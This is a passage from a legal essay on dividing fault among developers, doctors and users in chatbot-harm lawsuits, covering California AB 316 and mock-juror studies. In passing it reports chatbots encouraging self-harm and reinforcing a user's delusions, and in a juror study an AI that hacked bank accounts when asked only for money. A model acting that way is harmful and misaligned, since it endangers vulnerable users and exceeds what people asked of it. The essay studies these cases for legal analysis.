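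England and the EU's new directive both apply the joint rule. Under the directive, a third party's carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes the injured person, but her own fault can. British Columbia also applies the joint rule, but switches to several liability if the claimant is at fault. Maya's 10 percent share of fault for missed appointments would therefore cost her far more than a tenth of her award there if the psychiatrist could not pay.

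### Blaming the AI

The verdict form lists only people and companies, but jurors may think the chatbot itself did wrong. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, partly addresses this by barring developers from blaming the AI's autonomy. The section it added to the Civil Code, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system, so it also covers deployers.

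A defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may present evidence on "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". An analysis for the California Legislature attributes this clarification to amendments in the state Senate. According to Mondaq, the law does not create strict liability, so Maya must still prove a defect or carelessness and connect it to her illness. OpenAI could no longer argue that GPT-4o, and not the company, encouraged a user, but it could still argue that the user or his doctor shared the blame. Like SB 243, the law came after most of the conversations in the current suits. California courts do not usually apply new laws to past events, so claimants may have to argue that this one governs only what a party may say at trial.

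AB 316 rules out the AI's autonomy as an excuse but leaves open how to divide fault between user and developer. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes using the interaction log to find the point at which the system departed from what the user had authorized. His examples include a companion chatbot, modeled on the Garcia complaint, that drifts unprompted toward encouraging self-harm. He treats such drift as the company's responsibility. The test works well when the log shows a clear departure. Maya's log shows no clear departure, because she raised the mission and the complaint about her pills herself and the chatbot's replies reinforced both.

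Jurors who blame the AI have to assign that blame to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American volunteers to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. The cases concerned a fake kidnapping call, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data, and none was psychiatric. The volunteers first divided fault among the victim, the person who had used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. They then divided it again after being told that an AI cannot legally be at fault.

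Thirty-six percent of the volunteers had blamed the AI in at least one case. The AI had received some blame in 97 of the judgments, and in 71 of these (73 percent) the victim, the user or both received noticeably more blame once the AI was removed from the list. Much of that increase is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's share if their proportions stay the same. But in 27 percent of the judgments, the victim or the user gained more than proportion would explain. One volunteer first assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 35 to the user, 40 to the company and 15 to the AI. With the AI removed, the same volunteer assigned 25 percent to the victim, 45 to the user and 30 to the company.

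In those cases the user and the victim were different people. A person who sues over her own conversations with a chatbot is both, so blame that moves to either of them would come out of her award. If a jury would give the AI 20 percent, the developer 48, the psychiatrist 24 and Maya 8, the amounts she could make the developer pay differ widely:

| Where the AI's 20 percent goes | Developer | Psychiatrist | Maya | Most the developer must pay |
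|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the developer | 68% | 24% | 8% | $698,400 |
| To all three in proportion | 60% | 30% | 10% | $648,000 |
| All to Maya | 48% | 24% | 28% | $518,400 |

The weight-loss case is the closest to Maya's. A man with a kidney condition followed an AI's diet plan and a friend's suggestion to fast, ignored the plan's warning that people with kidney disease should see a doctor, and went to the hospital. The volunteers put an average of 64 percent of the fault on him, although the researchers had written the story to suggest about 50. Jurors like these volunteers might assign much of the fault to a user who ignored a hundred referrals. The differences between the cases help Maya, however, because the man's diet plan was safe, his friend's advice caused the harm, and he had told nobody about his kidneys.

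Nguyen and colleagues also explained rules such as the 50 percent bar to some volunteers, to see whether they would shift fault to save the victim's award. Only 10 of these volunteers' 258 judgments crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among volunteers who had not heard of one. One volunteer lowered a victim's share from 50 to 49 percent and otherwise repeated the same reasons. Real juries may shift fault more often. An earlier study of actual verdicts, which Nguyen's team cites, found that juries in states with a 51 percent bar were less likely to put victims above 50 percent. Unlike real jurors, the volunteers all had degrees, read a paragraph instead of hearing a trial, and never had to persuade another juror.

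The researchers propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. That would protect a victim when a user cannot pay, but they concede that it does not help when fault is assigned to the victim. It also would not cover Maya's psychiatrist, who neither deployed nor used the chatbot.

Experiments by Carro and Lagnado suggest that people may blame a user less when the user did not ask for the harmful act. All five experiments, with 50 to 160 participants each, used the story of the AI that hacked bank accounts. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, the AI's rating fell to 47 and the user's rose to 87. A developer will therefore want to present a harmful reply as something the user asked for.

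Another experiment added a developer that had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants rated the developer highly as a cause, and about equally in both versions. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, but their ratings of the user fell, significantly so when the user had asked only for money. Evidence of rushed testing may therefore help a family prove carelessness and also make jurors less inclined to blame the person who typed the messages. The ratings were on separate scales that did not have to add up to 100, so they show the direction in which blame shifted but not each party's percentage of fault.

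A claimant's lawyer can also ask the judge to instruct jurors that the chatbot's replies count as the developer's conduct. AB 316 does not require that instruction, but it supports the request, because a developer barred from blaming its AI has little ground to object when jurors treat the AI's words as the developer's own.
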